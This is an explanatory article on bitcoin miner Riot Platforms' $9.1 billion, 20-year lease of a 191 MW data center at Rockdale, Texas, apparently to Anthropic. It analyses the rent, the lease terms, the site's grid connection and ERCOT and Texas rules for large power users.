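# Anthropic's $9.1 billion data center lease from the bitcoin miner Riot at Rockdale, Texas

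## What was announced, and how the tenant was identified

On 10 August 2026 Riot Platforms, an American bitcoin mining company, announced that it had leased out 191 megawatts (MW) of data center capacity at its campus in Rockdale, Texas, for 20 years. Riot described the tenant only as a "leading frontier AI lab", but almost all the evidence points to Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Riot Platforms (2026) expects the lease to bring in about $9.1 billion through June 2048, and more if the tenant extends it. The $9.1 billion is still a forecast, because the building does not exist yet and Riot expects to deliver the first 96 MW in December 2027 and the full 191 MW by June 2028.

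### The landlord and the tenant

Riot is based in Castle Rock, Colorado, and its shares trade on the Nasdaq. According to Outlook Business, the company made diagnostic machinery for the biotech industry under the name Bioptix before it turned to bitcoin. It now mines in central Texas and Kentucky and owns engineering and fabrication facilities in Denver and Houston.

Riot has only recently moved into data centers for other companies. Kansal (2025), in *Riot Platforms bets on AI-era data centers as Bitcoin windfall boosts earnings*, reported that Riot had just begun developing 112 MW of new capacity at Corsicana, its other large Texas site. Its first outside tenant, in January 2026, was the chip designer AMD. AMD leased 25 MW at Rockdale with the right to expand to 200 MW, according to *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on Rockdale Land Acquisition* (2026), an announcement by Foley & Lardner,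 the law firm that acted for Riot. AMD has since signed for another 25 MW.

The new lease is very large compared with Riot's business at the time of signing. In the second quarter of 2026, Riot took in $174.2 million, including $113.7 million from mining and $23.2 million from data centers. Most of the data center revenue was payment for fitting out AMD's space, and $4.9 million was rent. Riot forecasts that the Rockdale lease will bring in an average of about $457 million a year, or $114 million a quarter.

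Anthropic is a San Francisco company founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees. It trains large language models, sells subscriptions to them and charges other businesses to use them in their products. Its legal name is Anthropic PBC, for "public benefit corporation", a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Riot called its tenant a "frontier AI lab", the industry's usual term for one of the few developers with the most capable models.

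An AI developer needs computers to train new models, which can occupy many thousands of processors for weeks or months, and to answer customers' requests, which occupies more processors around the clock. Anthropic has been short of computing for both. Outlook Business lists the Riot lease alongside a $10 billion agreement with the infrastructure startup Volta Infra Holdings and nearly $45 billion of computing from Elon Musk's company xAI.

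### What a bitcoin mine and an AI data center do with electricity

Bitcoin has no central bank. A worldwide network of computers keeps the record of who owns what, and whoever first solves a numerical puzzle adds the next batch of transactions. The puzzle is to find a number that, when put through a fixed mathematical function, gives a result below a certain target. Nobody knows a shortcut, so miners try trillions of random numbers each second on chips that can do nothing else. The winner receives newly issued bitcoin and the batch's transaction fees. About every two weeks the network adjusts the target so that a new batch comes roughly every ten minutes, however many machines are competing.

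A mine is therefore a building full of machines that use electricity to make guesses. Electricity is the main running cost, accounting for $73.5 million of the $89.3 million that Riot spent on its own mining in the second quarter of 2026, excluding depreciation of the machines.

No customer is waiting for any particular guess, so a miner can switch off at short notice and lose only the bitcoin it might have earned in the meantime. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, has programs that pay large users for curtailment, or cutting their power use when the grid is short of power or prices are high. Riot earned $10.1 million in curtailment credits during the quarter.

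Like a bitcoin mine, an AI data center uses electricity to run calculations and gives off heat, but its customers need the results. Thousands of processors may work on one calculation at once, exchanging results over a fast internal network, and a power fault can stop all of them. The chips are expensive, and owners recover the cost by keeping them busy. The building therefore needs far more cooling than a mine and an uninterrupted power supply. Riot is building Rockdale to "Tier 3", an industry rating that means staff can take any single piece of power or cooling equipment out of service without shutting down the computers.

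For that reason Anthropic is moving into a new data center, not Riot's old mining halls. On a call with analysts on the day of the announcement, Riot Platforms (2026) described a "build-to-suit" data center, meaning one built to the tenant's specifications, on land that Riot had acquired earlier in the year and had already cleared and graded. Some coverage gave a different impression. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs a $9.1bn, 20-year cloud deal with bitcoin miner Riot Platforms* (2026) wrote of "the repurposed sheds of a crypto business". The interconnection, the approved physical and contractual link between the site and the grid, does carry over from mining. The Rockdale campus already had one in use, and a developer starting on an empty field might wait years for it.

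### Megawatts, and which megawatts

Landlords measure data centers by electrical power because power limits how many computers a building can run. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and measures the rate of energy use. Computers drawing 191 MW for a full day would use 4,584 megawatt-hours. Outlook Business compares 191 MW to the power that roughly 143,000 homes use at any given time.

Reports on Riot use two measures of power that are easily confused. The 191 MW at Rockdale is critical IT capacity, the electrical power available to the computers themselves. Utility power is what a site may draw from the grid, which must also cover cooling, lighting and losses in transformers and cables. According to its August figures, Riot had approval for 1,000 MW of utility power at Corsicana and expected it to support 756 MW of critical IT capacity, so about a quarter of the supply would not reach the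 computers. At the same ratio, Rockdale's 191 MW would require about 250 MW from the grid.

That ratio is only a guide, since it depends on the climate, the cooling system and how much spare capacity the designer wants. Riot's own figure for Corsicana changed within three months, to 910 MW of critical IT capacity in the lease it signed for that campus in November. Subtracting 191 MW from 700 MW would not show how much room Rockdale has left, because the 700 MW that Foley & Lardner gave as the site's potential is gross power, while the 191 MW is critical IT capacity.

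### A lease of a building, not a purchase of computing

Riot announced a "Data Center Lease and Services Agreement", but much of the press described the deal as a purchase of computing rather than a lease. The Next Web put "cloud deal" in its headline. *3个月狂砸600亿美元！Anthropic再签91亿算力大单，与比特币矿企Riot达成长约*, an article by 赵 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, called it a long-term cloud computing contract.

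A cloud computing customer pays to use a supplier's machines over a network, and the supplier buys the processors, houses and powers them, and replaces them when they break. In a data center lease, the landlord provides the building, with power and cooling up to an agreed number of megawatts, and the tenant installs its own equipment. The tenant can choose its chips, but it bears the loss if they turn out to be a poor choice or if something much better comes out two years later.

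Riot Platforms appears to be supplying the Rockdale building and its electrical and cooling equipment without the AI hardware. Its description of the project includes a build-to-suit data center and a schedule for delivering electrical capacity, but no AI chips. Riot gave an illustrative construction cost of $11 million to $12 million per megawatt of critical IT capacity, or $2.1 billion to $2.3 billion in total. That is a plausible price for the building and equipment, but the AI servers to fill it would cost several times as much.

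Riot did not say in its release what the "services" in the title are. They may include fitting out the tenant's space, for which Riot earns service revenue separately from rent under its AMD lease. They could plausibly also include running and maintaining the power and cooling equipment.

Wallstreetcn's reporter added the $9.1 billion to the Volta and xAI agreements for a total of more than $60 billion in computing purchases. But the $9.1 billion is rent and does not include computing. Anthropic or a supplier working for it must also pay for processors and install them before the Rockdale building can be used to train or run models.

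How much computing 191 MW can support depends on the chips installed. Each new generation tends to do more calculations with the same electricity, and a 20-year lease will outlast several generations. If the tenant keeps replacing the hardware, the same hall could do far more computing in 2038 than in 2028.

### How the tenant came to be named

Riot named AMD when it announced their lease in January, but it withheld the tenant's name in August, presumably because the tenant wanted it to. *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease*, a notice from Riot's law firm, Foley & Lardner, repeats the size, length and value of the Rockdale lease and also calls the tenant only "a leading frontier AI lab". The notice is good evidence that the lease exists, but it doesn't show who signed it.

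Riot did reveal some details that helped narrow down who the tenant could be. It told analysts that it had contracted "directly" with the lab, which rules out an intermediary that rents buildings and resells the capacity. It also said that it was still finalizing an investment-grade credit backstop, a promise by a financially stronger company to pay the rent if the tenant does not. Google, Microsoft or Meta would hardly need one. These details fit both Anthropic and OpenAI.

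Bloomberg reported on the same day that the tenant was Anthropic, citing people familiar with the matter. The Block credited Bloomberg with the identification in *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026) and asked Riot to confirm it. According to 赵, Riot declined to comment and Anthropic did not respond. A day later, w.media's *Anthropic signs US$ 9.1 billion computing deal with Riot Platforms* (2026) noted that neither company had made an official statement.

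Dozens of headlines in the following days stated the tenancy as a fact, but Outlook Business, The Block and Wallstreetcn all relied on Bloomberg, so the public evidence at that point came from one news organization and its unnamed sources. That is respectable evidence for a business story of this kind, particularly when neither party denies it, but it is weaker than a signed document.

Better evidence came on 4 November 2026, when Riot published its third-quarter results and announced the much larger lease at Corsicana. Riot again did not name the lab, but 品傳媒's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the release, describes the Rockdale lease as an earlier one with the same AI lab. The totals in that summary also show that the August lease was still in force, since Riot's 1,151 MW under contract is the sum of the 910 MW at Corsicana, the 191 MW at Rockdale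 and AMD's 50 MW.

Riot's quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a Form 10-Q of the same date, reportedly identifies the Corsicana tenant as Anthropic PBC. Riot's release links that tenant to Rockdale, so the two documents together point to Anthropic as the Rockdale tenant. This is much stronger evidence than an anonymous tip, because a company that misstates a major customer in a securities filing risks legal trouble. It also agrees with what Bloomberg's sources said in August. It is reasonable to treat Anthropic as the tenant, although the November evidence comes entirely from Riot, the landlord.

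## The lease terms and what the rent comes to

Riot published the total rent it expects from Anthropic, with and without extensions, but not the rent for any single year or how fast the rent rises. The totals are enough to estimate both. By these estimates, Anthropic will pay about $340 million in the first full year, well below the $457 million average that Riot quoted.

### Dates, extensions and space

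The 20-year term begins when Riot Platforms has delivered the full 191 MW, due in June 2028. Anthropic will start paying rent in December 2027, when the first 96 MW is due. If both dates hold, it will pay rent for 20 and a half years. On its August call, Riot described the term as "a little longer than 20 years" from the first delivery.

Riot has said that the lease ends 20 years after full delivery and also that it ends in June 2048. These dates match only if Riot finishes on time. If the second half of the building is six months late and the end date is fixed, Riot loses six months of rent on that half. Riot would still get the full 20 years of rent, but later, if the end date moves with delivery. Riot did not say in August which applies.

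Anthropic can extend the lease twice after 2048, by five years each time. Riot Platforms puts the total at about $16.1 billion if Anthropic uses both extensions, so the ten extra years would bring in about $7.0 billion. Since Riot can already calculate this amount, the lease presumably sets the extension rent by a formula rather than by market rates in 2048.

Only Anthropic can choose to extend the lease. It can stay if the rent is below the price of similar space in 2048. It can also leave, or threaten to leave and ask for a lower rent, if similar space is cheaper or the building is out of date. Riot is therefore not assured any of the $7.0 billion, and the $16.1 billion is better read as a best case than as a forecast.

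Tenants of large data centers normally pay for the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. According to 品傳媒, Riot has said its later lease at Corsicana works this way. Riot did not say this about Rockdale, but it could hardly forecast revenue through 2048 if the rent depended on how much capacity Anthropic used.

AMD has a right to rent more space at Rockdale, but Riot did not mention one for Anthropic. When an analyst asked whether existing tenants would get preference for the rest of the site, Riot's chief executive, Jason Les, said the company's only preference was for tenants that would pay the most and had good enough credit, or a strong enough backer, to secure cheap financing.

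### Who pays the running costs

Riot forecasts a net operating income (NOI) margin of 80 to 90 percent. NOI is rent and related income less the cost of running the property, before interest, tax and depreciation. At that margin, NOI would be $7.3 billion to $8.2 billion over the 20 years, or an average of $365 million to $411 million a year. That leaves $46 million to $92 million a year for running costs, or roughly $20 to $40 a month per kilowatt.

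Under a triple-net lease, the tenant pays property tax, insurance and maintenance as well as rent, so the landlord's costs are much lower. Riot's Corsicana lease is triple-net, and 品傳媒 puts the forecast margin there at about 99 percent. At Rockdale, Riot must be paying a good part of the running costs itself. Those costs probably include staff to operate the power and cooling equipment, because Les told analysts that the Rockdale margin forecast drew on Riot's experience operating AMD's space and on an operations team it had built up over the past year.

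The AMD lease is the only test of the forecast so far. Riot earned a gross margin of 84 percent on AMD's rent in the second quarter of 2026, although most of the space opened only in mid-May. Riot expects AMD's 50 MW to bring in an average of $63.6 million a year and leave $51 million of NOI, so running costs would be about $21 per kilowatt a month. If Anthropic's building cost the same per kilowatt to run, the margin would be close to 90 percent. It may well cost more, because a Tier 3 building has more backup equipment to maintain than the simpler design AMD took.

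Riot did not say who pays for the electricity, but it is probably Anthropic. In the second quarter, Riot paid 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour for its own power after curtailment credits. If the new building drew about 250 MW from the grid around the clock, electricity at that price would cost about $79 million a year, or about 23 percent of the estimated first-year rent. That is more than the 10 to 20 percent that Riot is allowing for all of its costs. The real price would probably be higher, since an AI data center can't earn curtailment credits as freely as a mine can.

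This calculation is not conclusive, because the building may draw less than its full load. Still, Riot would struggle to reach even an 80 percent margin if it paid for power out of the rent. More likely, either Anthropic will buy electricity directly from a supplier, or Riot will buy it and charge Anthropic separately from the $9.1 billion. Either way, Anthropic would pay more than $400 million for the building in the first full year.

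### Terms that Riot left out

Riot's August release, the call and the notice from Foley & Lardner all omit several other terms that could change what the lease is worth to each side.

If the building is late, Riot could owe Anthropic a penalty. Tenants often negotiate free rent or a daily payment for delay, and sometimes a right to cancel after a final deadline. Even without a penalty, Riot would miss out on about $14 million of rent for each month that the first 96 MW was late, and about $28 million a month once the whole building was overdue. It might recover some of that at the end of the lease if the end date moves back.

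It is also unclear whether Anthropic can leave early. Riot calls the $9.1 billion "contracted" revenue, which suggests that Anthropic cannot leave freely, but large leases sometimes let the tenant leave partway through for a fee. Such a right would matter a great deal here because the rent rises over time. On the estimates below, Anthropic would pay about $3.9 billion in the first ten years and $5.2 billion in the second ten.

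The right to sublet also matters because an AI company can't know how much space, or what kind, it will need in the 2040s. If the lease allows it, Anthropic could sublet unwanted space to another company and recover some of the rent. Landlords commonly insist on approving the new occupant and keeping the original tenant liable. Without a right to sublet or leave, Anthropic would have to keep paying for an empty building or negotiate its way out.

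Data center landlords also usually promise a minimum level of reliability and cut the rent if they miss it. The Tier 3 rating covers only the equipment, and Riot has not said how much downtime the lease allows or what it would owe for an outage.

### What "total contract value" means

Riot calls the $9.1 billion the lease's "total contract value". It is the sum of all the payments Riot expects from Anthropic during the first term, with no adjustment for when the money arrives. It is not Riot's profit or the cost of the building. By the same measure, a 20-year apartment lease with rent starting at $2,000 a month and rising 3 percent a year would be worth about $645,000.

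Companies usually quote data center rents in dollars per kilowatt-month, the monthly price of one kilowatt of leased capacity. The Rockdale lease covers 191 MW for 20 years, so $9.1 billion averages about $199 per kilowatt-month.

Riot's average yearly revenue of $457 million is the same total, about $9.14 billion, divided by 20 years. In November Riot reportedly gave an average of $451 million. The difference could come from the early start on the first half of the building. The first 96 MW will earn rent for 20.5 years and the other 95 MW for 20, so the average megawatt will earn rent for about 20.25 years. Dividing the total by 20.25 gives $451 million. If this guess is right, Riot changed how it calculated the average and the rent stayed the same.

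### The yearly increase

An escalator is a fixed yearly percentage rise in rent written into a lease. Les told analysts that the Rockdale lease had escalators "in line with the market precedents", but he did not give the percentage. The two totals suggest that it is about 3 percent, though Riot did not announce that figure.

If the rent never rose, ten more years would bring in half as much as the first 20, or $4.55 billion. Riot expects $7.0 billion, so the rent must be far higher by then. Suppose it rises by the same proportion, g, every year, including during the extensions. The rent for the ten extra years, divided by the rent for the first 20, is then:

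(1 + g)^20 × [(1 + g)^10 − 1] ÷ [(1 + g)^20 − 1]

The ratio of Riot's totals is 7.0 to 9.1, or 0.77. The formula gives 0.72 for an escalator of 2.5 percent, 0.77 for 3 percent and 0.83 for 3.5 percent. Riot rounded both totals to the nearest $100 million, so any rate from about 2.8 to 3.1 percent would fit.

The first year's rent follows from the escalator. When rent rises 3 percent a year, 20 years of it add up to 26.87 times the first year's amount. Dividing $9.1 billion by 26.87 gives a first-year rent of about $339 million, or $148 per kilowatt-month. The rent would then rise as follows:

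| Year of the lease | Dates | Estimated rent for the year | Per kilowatt-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2028–29 | $339 million | $148 |
| 5 | 2032–33 | $381 million | $166 |
| 10 | 2037–38 | $442 million | $193 |
| 15 | 2042–43 | $512 million | $223 |
| 20 | 2047–48 | $594 million | $259 |
| 21, if extended | 2048–49 | $612 million | $267 |
| 30, if extended twice | 2057–58 | $798 million | $348 |

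On this estimate, Anthropic would not pay the average of $199 until the eleventh year. The first extension would bring Riot about $3.2 billion and the second about $3.8 billion.

The estimate depends on the rent rising at a constant rate. A 2 percent escalator with a one-time 15 percent jump in 2048 would produce the same two totals but a higher first-year rent, about $375 million. The $9.1 billion may also include about $85 million for the first 96 MW between December 2027 and June 2028, but excluding that would lower the first-year rent by only about $3 million. The rent would also be lower if the total includes service fees.

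Riot's lease with AMD supports an annual rent increase of about 3 percent. In MarketBeat's *Riot Platforms Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Riot expected AMD's 50 MW to be earning $55.6 million a year by the end of 2027, and an average of $63.6 million a year over the whole lease. AMD accounts for roughly $0.7 billion of Riot's contracted revenue, which implies a term of ten or eleven years at that average. Rent starting at $55.6 million and rising 3 percent a year would average about $64 million over ten years. Riot may have given its two tenants different escalators, but the AMD figures at least show that 3 percent would be ordinary for Riot.

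Because the rent rises by a fixed 3 percent a year, the two companies share the risk of inflation. If prices rise faster than that, Anthropic's rent falls in real terms, while Riot has to pay higher wages and repair bills out of it. For example, if Riot's running costs began at 15 percent of the rent and grew by 5 percent a year, its margin would fall from 85 percent in the first year to 78 percent in the twentieth. That would still be comfortable, but below the range Riot forecasts for the whole term.

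The escalator will also make Riot's reported revenue differ from the cash it receives. Under US accounting rules, a landlord with fixed rent increases generally reports the total rent in equal amounts over the lease. Riot appears to account for AMD's rent this way. In the third quarter of 2026, when AMD had 25 MW in use, Riot reported about $7.7 million of base rent, according to 品傳媒. That is $30.8 million a year, which is closer to half of the $63.6 million average annual rent for 50 MW than to half of the $55.6 million starting rent. If Riot treats the Anthropic lease the same way, it could report more than $450 million in revenue in the first full year while receiving about $340 million in cash.

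### What 20 years of rent is worth at the start

A dollar of rent in 2048 is worth much less than a dollar in 2028, because Riot can invest the earlier dollar for 20 years and prices will probably have risen. Investors allow for this by discounting, which means reducing each future payment based on the yearly return they could expect elsewhere. At 8 percent, $100 due in one year is worth $92.59 today, and $100 due in 20 years is worth $21.45.

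Discounted at 8 percent, the 20 years of rent are worth about $4.1 billion at the start of the full term in June 2028, less than half of the $9.1 billion total. This assumes that rent rises 3 percent a year and is paid at the end of each year; monthly payments would raise the value to about $4.3 billion. Discounting reduces the largest payments the most because they come last, and the estimated $594 million for the final year is worth only $127 million in 2028. When Riot signed the lease in August 2026, the same 20 years of rent were worth about $3.6 billion.

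The rent is worth $4.9 billion in 2028 at a discount rate of 6 percent, but only $3.5 billion at 10 percent. A low rate would suit a tenant that is almost certain to pay for 20 years. Unless a stronger company guarantees the rent, the rate should be higher for a young company whose business could look very different by then.

The $9.1 billion total is also large because it includes rent increases. Twenty years at the estimated first-year rent would come to $6.8 billion, and the increases add the other $2.3 billion. Much of that addition may only keep up with inflation. If inflation averaged 2.5 percent a year, the $594 million due in the last year would be worth about $371 million in first-year dollars.

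The two extensions would add $7.0 billion in rent, raising the total from $9.1 billion to $16.1 billion. That $7.0 billion would be worth only about $1.0 billion in 2028 if Anthropic were certain to use both extensions, and it is worth less because Anthropic may not. The increase therefore matters much less to an investor valuing the lease than a press release would suggest.

The lease could still be profitable for Riot. If the forecast NOI margin holds, $3.3 billion to $3.7 billion of the $4.1 billion would remain after running costs, which is more than the illustrative construction cost of $2.1 billion to $2.3 billion. The difference is before interest and tax, and it would shrink if Riot built late or overspent.

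### How the rent compares with others

It is hard to tell whether Anthropic is paying a high rent. Landlords of very large data centers seldom publish the starting rent, and property brokers' published averages usually describe much smaller spaces, often a few hundred kilowatts. Quoted rents also differ in what they include. A rent that covers staff and maintenance should be higher than a triple-net rent for an identical building.

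The estimated starting rent of $148 per kilowatt-month is a better comparison for rents quoted in 2026 than the $199 average, which includes increases through 2048. But the $148 is still a 2028 price, because the full term begins that year.

Riot's other leases are the closest comparisons. AMD pays $55.6 million a year for 50 MW, or about $93 per kilowatt-month, so Anthropic's estimated starting rent is about 60 percent higher for space on the same campus. But AMD's space costs Riot about $3.4 million per megawatt to build, less than a third of what Riot expects to spend on Anthropic's. AMD's annual rent is therefore about a third of the construction cost of its space, while Anthropic's first-year rent would be about 15 percent. At Corsicana, where the tenant bears most of the building and running costs, the rent averages about $165 per kilowatt-month over 15 years.

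On the August call, John Todaro of the investment bank Needham said the lease had "pretty good economics per megawatt", and Paul Golding of Macquarie called the pricing "quite strong". Both analysts follow companies like Riot and see many such deals, but they were also congratulating the management and gave no figures for other landlords. Riot said its escalators were in line with the market, but that comparison covers only how fast the rent rises, not the starting rent.

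## The Rockdale site and its grid connection

Much of what Anthropic is renting at Rockdale is early access to the grid. Its building will need roughly 250 MW from the grid, and the site already has 700 MW of approved power and the lines to deliver it. Riot could put up the building on almost any flat land in Texas, but could not connect it to the grid elsewhere by December 2027.

### From aluminum to bitcoin

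Rockdale is a small town in Milam County, northeast of Austin. The aluminum company Alcoa opened a smelter nearby in the early 1950s, beside deposits of lignite, a low-grade coal that fueled its power plants. A smelter separates aluminum from its ore by passing a very large current through it day and night, so the site needed hundreds of megawatts and heavy transmission equipment. The county lost some of its largest employers when Alcoa stopped smelting there in 2008 and the last coal plant closed in 2018, but the high-voltage lines remained in place.

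Bitcoin miners came to Rockdale for those lines. Whinstone started a mine on part of the old Alcoa property in 2020, and Riot bought Whinstone from its German owner, Northern Data, in May 2021. Riot agreed to pay $80 million in cash and 11.8 million of its own shares, worth about $651 million in total when the companies announced the deal. The mine had about 300 MW in use at the time, and Riot then expanded it.

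Riot owned the mine but rented the land under it until January 2026, when it bought the 200 acres for $96 million. It raised the money by selling about 1,080 bitcoin at roughly $89,000 each. The same coins would have brought in only about $63 million at the end of June. The price works out to $480,000 an acre, far more than farmland in the area costs, and makes sense only because of the site's access to power. Owning the land also makes a long lease simpler, because a landlord that rents its site can't safely promise a tenant more years than its own lease allows. With extensions, Anthropic's lease could run to 2058.

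The two leases at Rockdale will not use all of the 700 MW. Anthropic and AMD have together contracted for 241 MW of critical IT capacity, and AMD has options on another 150 MW. If AMD exercised all its options, the two tenants would need about 430 to 520 MW from the grid, depending on which of Riot's ratios for Corsicana applies. That would leave about 180 to 270 MW. Les told analysts that Riot would keep mining with the spare power until it found tenants.

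### How a large project gets connected in 2026

A developer that wants 75 MW or more in ERCOT's territory sends a request to the utility that owns the local transmission lines. The request includes a schedule of how much power the developer wants and when. Engineers then simulate the grid with the new load. A steady-state study checks whether any line or transformer would overload, including when a neighboring line fails. A short-circuit study checks whether the breakers could interrupt the current from a fault, and a stability study checks whether voltage and frequency would settle afterwards. If the grid can't carry the load, the developer has to wait for new lines or accept less power.

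Until this year, utilities studied large users' projects one at a time. ERCOT (2026) found that each new project could invalidate the studies of others that were further along, so utilities had to repeat the work, which made everyone wait longer. By mid-2026, large users had asked for more than 438,000 MW, about five times the grid's record demand. Data centers accounted for nearly 90 percent of that.

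The queue exaggerates demand, because developers often apply at several sites and build at one. Les complained about "phantom" requests on the August call. Far fewer projects were close to switching on. A large load must complete a quarterly stability assessment before starting up, and ERCOT expected only six loads in the August round, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), a law firm's note to clients.

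The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a new method on 18 June 2026, under which ERCOT studies all eligible projects together and divides the available grid capacity among them. ERCOT calls the first group "Batch Zero" and sorts projects into three classes. A "base load" keeps the power it was allocated in earlier studies, a "studied load" competes for the rest, and an "excluded load" waits for a later batch.

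To enter Batch Zero as a studied load, a developer generally needed earlier engineering studies, a claim on the land and a financial guarantee of $50,000 per megawatt, or $12.5 million for a 250 MW project. ERCOT then works out how much power each project can have in each year from 2028 to 2032. The ERCOT (2026) planning guide sets a minimum allocation of 100 MW for an ordinary project that has asked for more than that. If the grid could spare only 80 MW for such a project in 2028, it would get nothing that year.

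The planned dates show how far ahead Rockdale is:

| Date | Batch Zero | Anthropic's building |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Deadlines for data and guarantees | |
| August 2026 | ERCOT due to classify projects | Riot announces the lease |
| April 2027 | ERCOT due to report each project's share | |
| Second quarter of 2027 | Developers must commit | |
| Fall 2027 | ERCOT due to publish a transmission plan | |
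| December 2027 | | First 96 MW due |
| January 2028 | Earliest start for a studied load | |
| June 2028 | | Full 191 MW due |

A load studied in Batch Zero could start just one month after Anthropic's first 96 MW if it were granted all the power its developer requested, but the developer would not know how much it would get until spring 2027. It would have to order equipment and start building before it knew, or wait and finish much later. A developer that first applied in August 2026 would have missed Batch Zero, and ERCOT does not plan to take applications for the next batch until summer 2027. If that study takes as long as the first, the developer will learn how much power it will get in 2028.

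A project in the batch can get more power early if it lets ERCOT reduce its demand whenever local lines are congested, or if it builds its own power plant on the site. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) on the batch rules allowed 8 to 12 months to set up the demand-reduction arrangement. Soos (2026), in *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections*, suggested that developers in a hurry look for ways to begin operating without ERCOT's approval. That usually means gas turbines, which are expensive and take time to obtain. An existing connection avoids most of these problems.

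### Whether Rockdale can skip the queue

On the August call, an analyst asked whether Riot was involved in the batch process. Les replied that Rockdale and Corsicana were "not subject" to it because both had operated for years under existing interconnection agreements. He added that such sites needed no further studies or approvals. This is essentially right for the mine at Rockdale, but it is right for the building that will partly replace the mine only if Riot meets certain conditions.

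Under ERCOT's planning guide, any large load that had switched on by 10 July 2026 counts as a base load, regardless of the age of its agreement, and ERCOT does not study its demand again. Rockdale had been running for about six years by then, so it appears in the Batch Zero study only as part of the existing grid against which ERCOT tests new loads.

Base-load status may not protect all 700 MW, however. For a site that started before 25 March 2022, ERCOT generally models the peak demand reported in its annual planning survey. For one that started later, it uses either that figure or the one in the site's start-up plan, whichever is lower. If Rockdale reported less than 700 MW, ERCOT could model the difference as available to other projects. Outsiders can't check this, because ERCOT keeps customers' data confidential.

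Switching from bitcoin to AI does not in itself trigger a new study, because ERCOT's guide does not list a change of use as a trigger. ERCOT reviews a change to an existing site if it raises peak demand by 75 MW or more. It also reviews a large site that moves or adds a connection point on a different circuit and a different bus (the set of conductors where lines meet in a substation).

An extra 250 MW on top of the mine's reported peak would be more than three times the 75 MW limit, so Riot will have to shut down mining machines as Anthropic's computers start up. Riot seems to be planning for this. In the second quarter of 2026 it wrote off $28 million of unfinished mining construction at Rockdale because it had decided to use that power for data centers.

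The connection point is harder to judge. Les said the building needs new high-voltage equipment and that Riot had already secured the transformers. Equipment installed behind the existing connection should not require a review, but a new feed from a different circuit could. Riot says the building will use its "existing, fully approved interconnection", which suggests the equipment will sit behind that connection.

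ERCOT could also try to treat Anthropic's building as a separate new large load. That seems unlikely if the building shares the mine's connection, because ERCOT defines large users by site rather than by building or tenant.

Riot will probably still have to report the change. ERCOT keeps a computer model of how each large load behaves during a disturbance, and AI servers with battery backup behave differently from mining machines. When a site changes enough to make its model wrong, the owner must give the utility a new one. Under the guide, submitting the new model is not a request for permission.

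None of this would help Riot get more than 700 MW. Les said the company was "actively pursuing" extra power at Rockdale, but an increase of 75 MW or more would have to go through a later batch.

### Why miners get paid to switch off

Supply and demand on a grid must match from second to second. When power is short, paying a large customer to stop drawing electricity can be cheaper than starting another power plant. Bitcoin mines can stop within minutes.

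Riot buys much of its power at fixed prices, which makes it more attractive to stop mining when wholesale prices spike. In the second quarter of 2026, its mining revenue came to about 6.5 cents for each kilowatt-hour it used. If the wholesale price jumps to $1 per kilowatt-hour on a hot evening, a 250 MW mine that stops for an hour gives up about $16,000 of bitcoin and releases power worth $250,000. How much of that $250,000 the miner keeps depends on its contract.

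Riot Platforms earned $31.1 million in curtailment credits in the first half of 2026, equal to 21 percent of what it spent on power for its own mining. This income is uneven, and about two-thirds of it came in the first quarter. In August 2023, during a Texas heat wave, Riot reported $31.7 million in power credits, more than three times the value of the bitcoin it mined that month. These figures cover the whole company, and Riot does not break out Rockdale's share.

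An AI data center has much more to lose by stopping. Anthropic's estimated first-year rent, excluding electricity and chips, is about 15 cents for every kilowatt-hour the building could draw, so its computing has to be worth considerably more than that for the lease to make sense. Customers also won't wait until the evening peak has passed for an answer from Claude.

AI computing can still be somewhat flexible. A company can pause a training run at a saved point and resume it later, and a data center with enough backup generators can run off the grid for a few hours without interrupting the computing. Either would be worth doing when electricity prices are highest. But Anthropic is unlikely to switch off as often as a miner, and Riot's curtailment income at Rockdale will probably shrink as the tenants take over the power.

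### What Texas requires of large users

Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, is the state's main response to the rush of data centers. The law requires large users to curtail their power use in emergencies, according to the *Large Load Update* from Texas RE, which monitors the grid's reliability. A new load of 75 MW or more that connects from 2026 onward must have equipment that lets ERCOT, the grid operator, cut it off when it orders blackouts to save the rest of the system. Developers must also disclose duplicate requests and show that they control their sites.

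The emergency cut-off rule does not apply to sites that connected before 2026, so it should not bind Rockdale unless regulators treat Anthropic's building as a new connection. This helps the tenant because, in a severe shortage, ERCOT could have a newer AI data center disconnected while Rockdale kept running, although no customer is completely safe from a blackout.

Governor Greg Abbott added demands in two letters in 2026. In the letter of 10 June, he told the utility commission to make data centers pay in full for the electric infrastructure they need, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026). He also told the commission and ERCOT to consider the effects on water and local communities, and to report back by 17 July.

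The second letter, dated 3 August, had a more immediate effect because it ordered an audit of all data centers "advancing through ERCOT's interconnection process" before any more could move forward. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) put the queue at 474,000 MW by then. Each project must disclose its owners, its tax breaks, where its power and water will come from, and what it will do about noise, light and traffic. ERCOT must refuse to connect any project that does not comply.

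As a result, ERCOT missed its August deadline for classifying Batch Zero projects and temporarily paused the study. Gibson Dunn stressed that the order was not a moratorium, and ERCOT had not asked to move the April 2027 date for results. ERCOT aimed to complete the governor's audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). By September it was planning to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

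The governor's letters are instructions to the commission and ERCOT, not statutes, and those two bodies then impose requirements on developers. The August letter covers projects seeking a connection, so it should not apply to Rockdale, for the same reasons that Rockdale is outside the queue. If the new building needed a new ERCOT study, it would probably have to pass the audit too.

Les welcomed the letter a week after it came out. He said that Riot already did what Abbott was asking of new data centers, and that the difficulty of getting new power made Riot's existing sites more valuable. Riot benefits from that argument, but the batch dates support his second claim.

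### Effects on the grid and the neighbors

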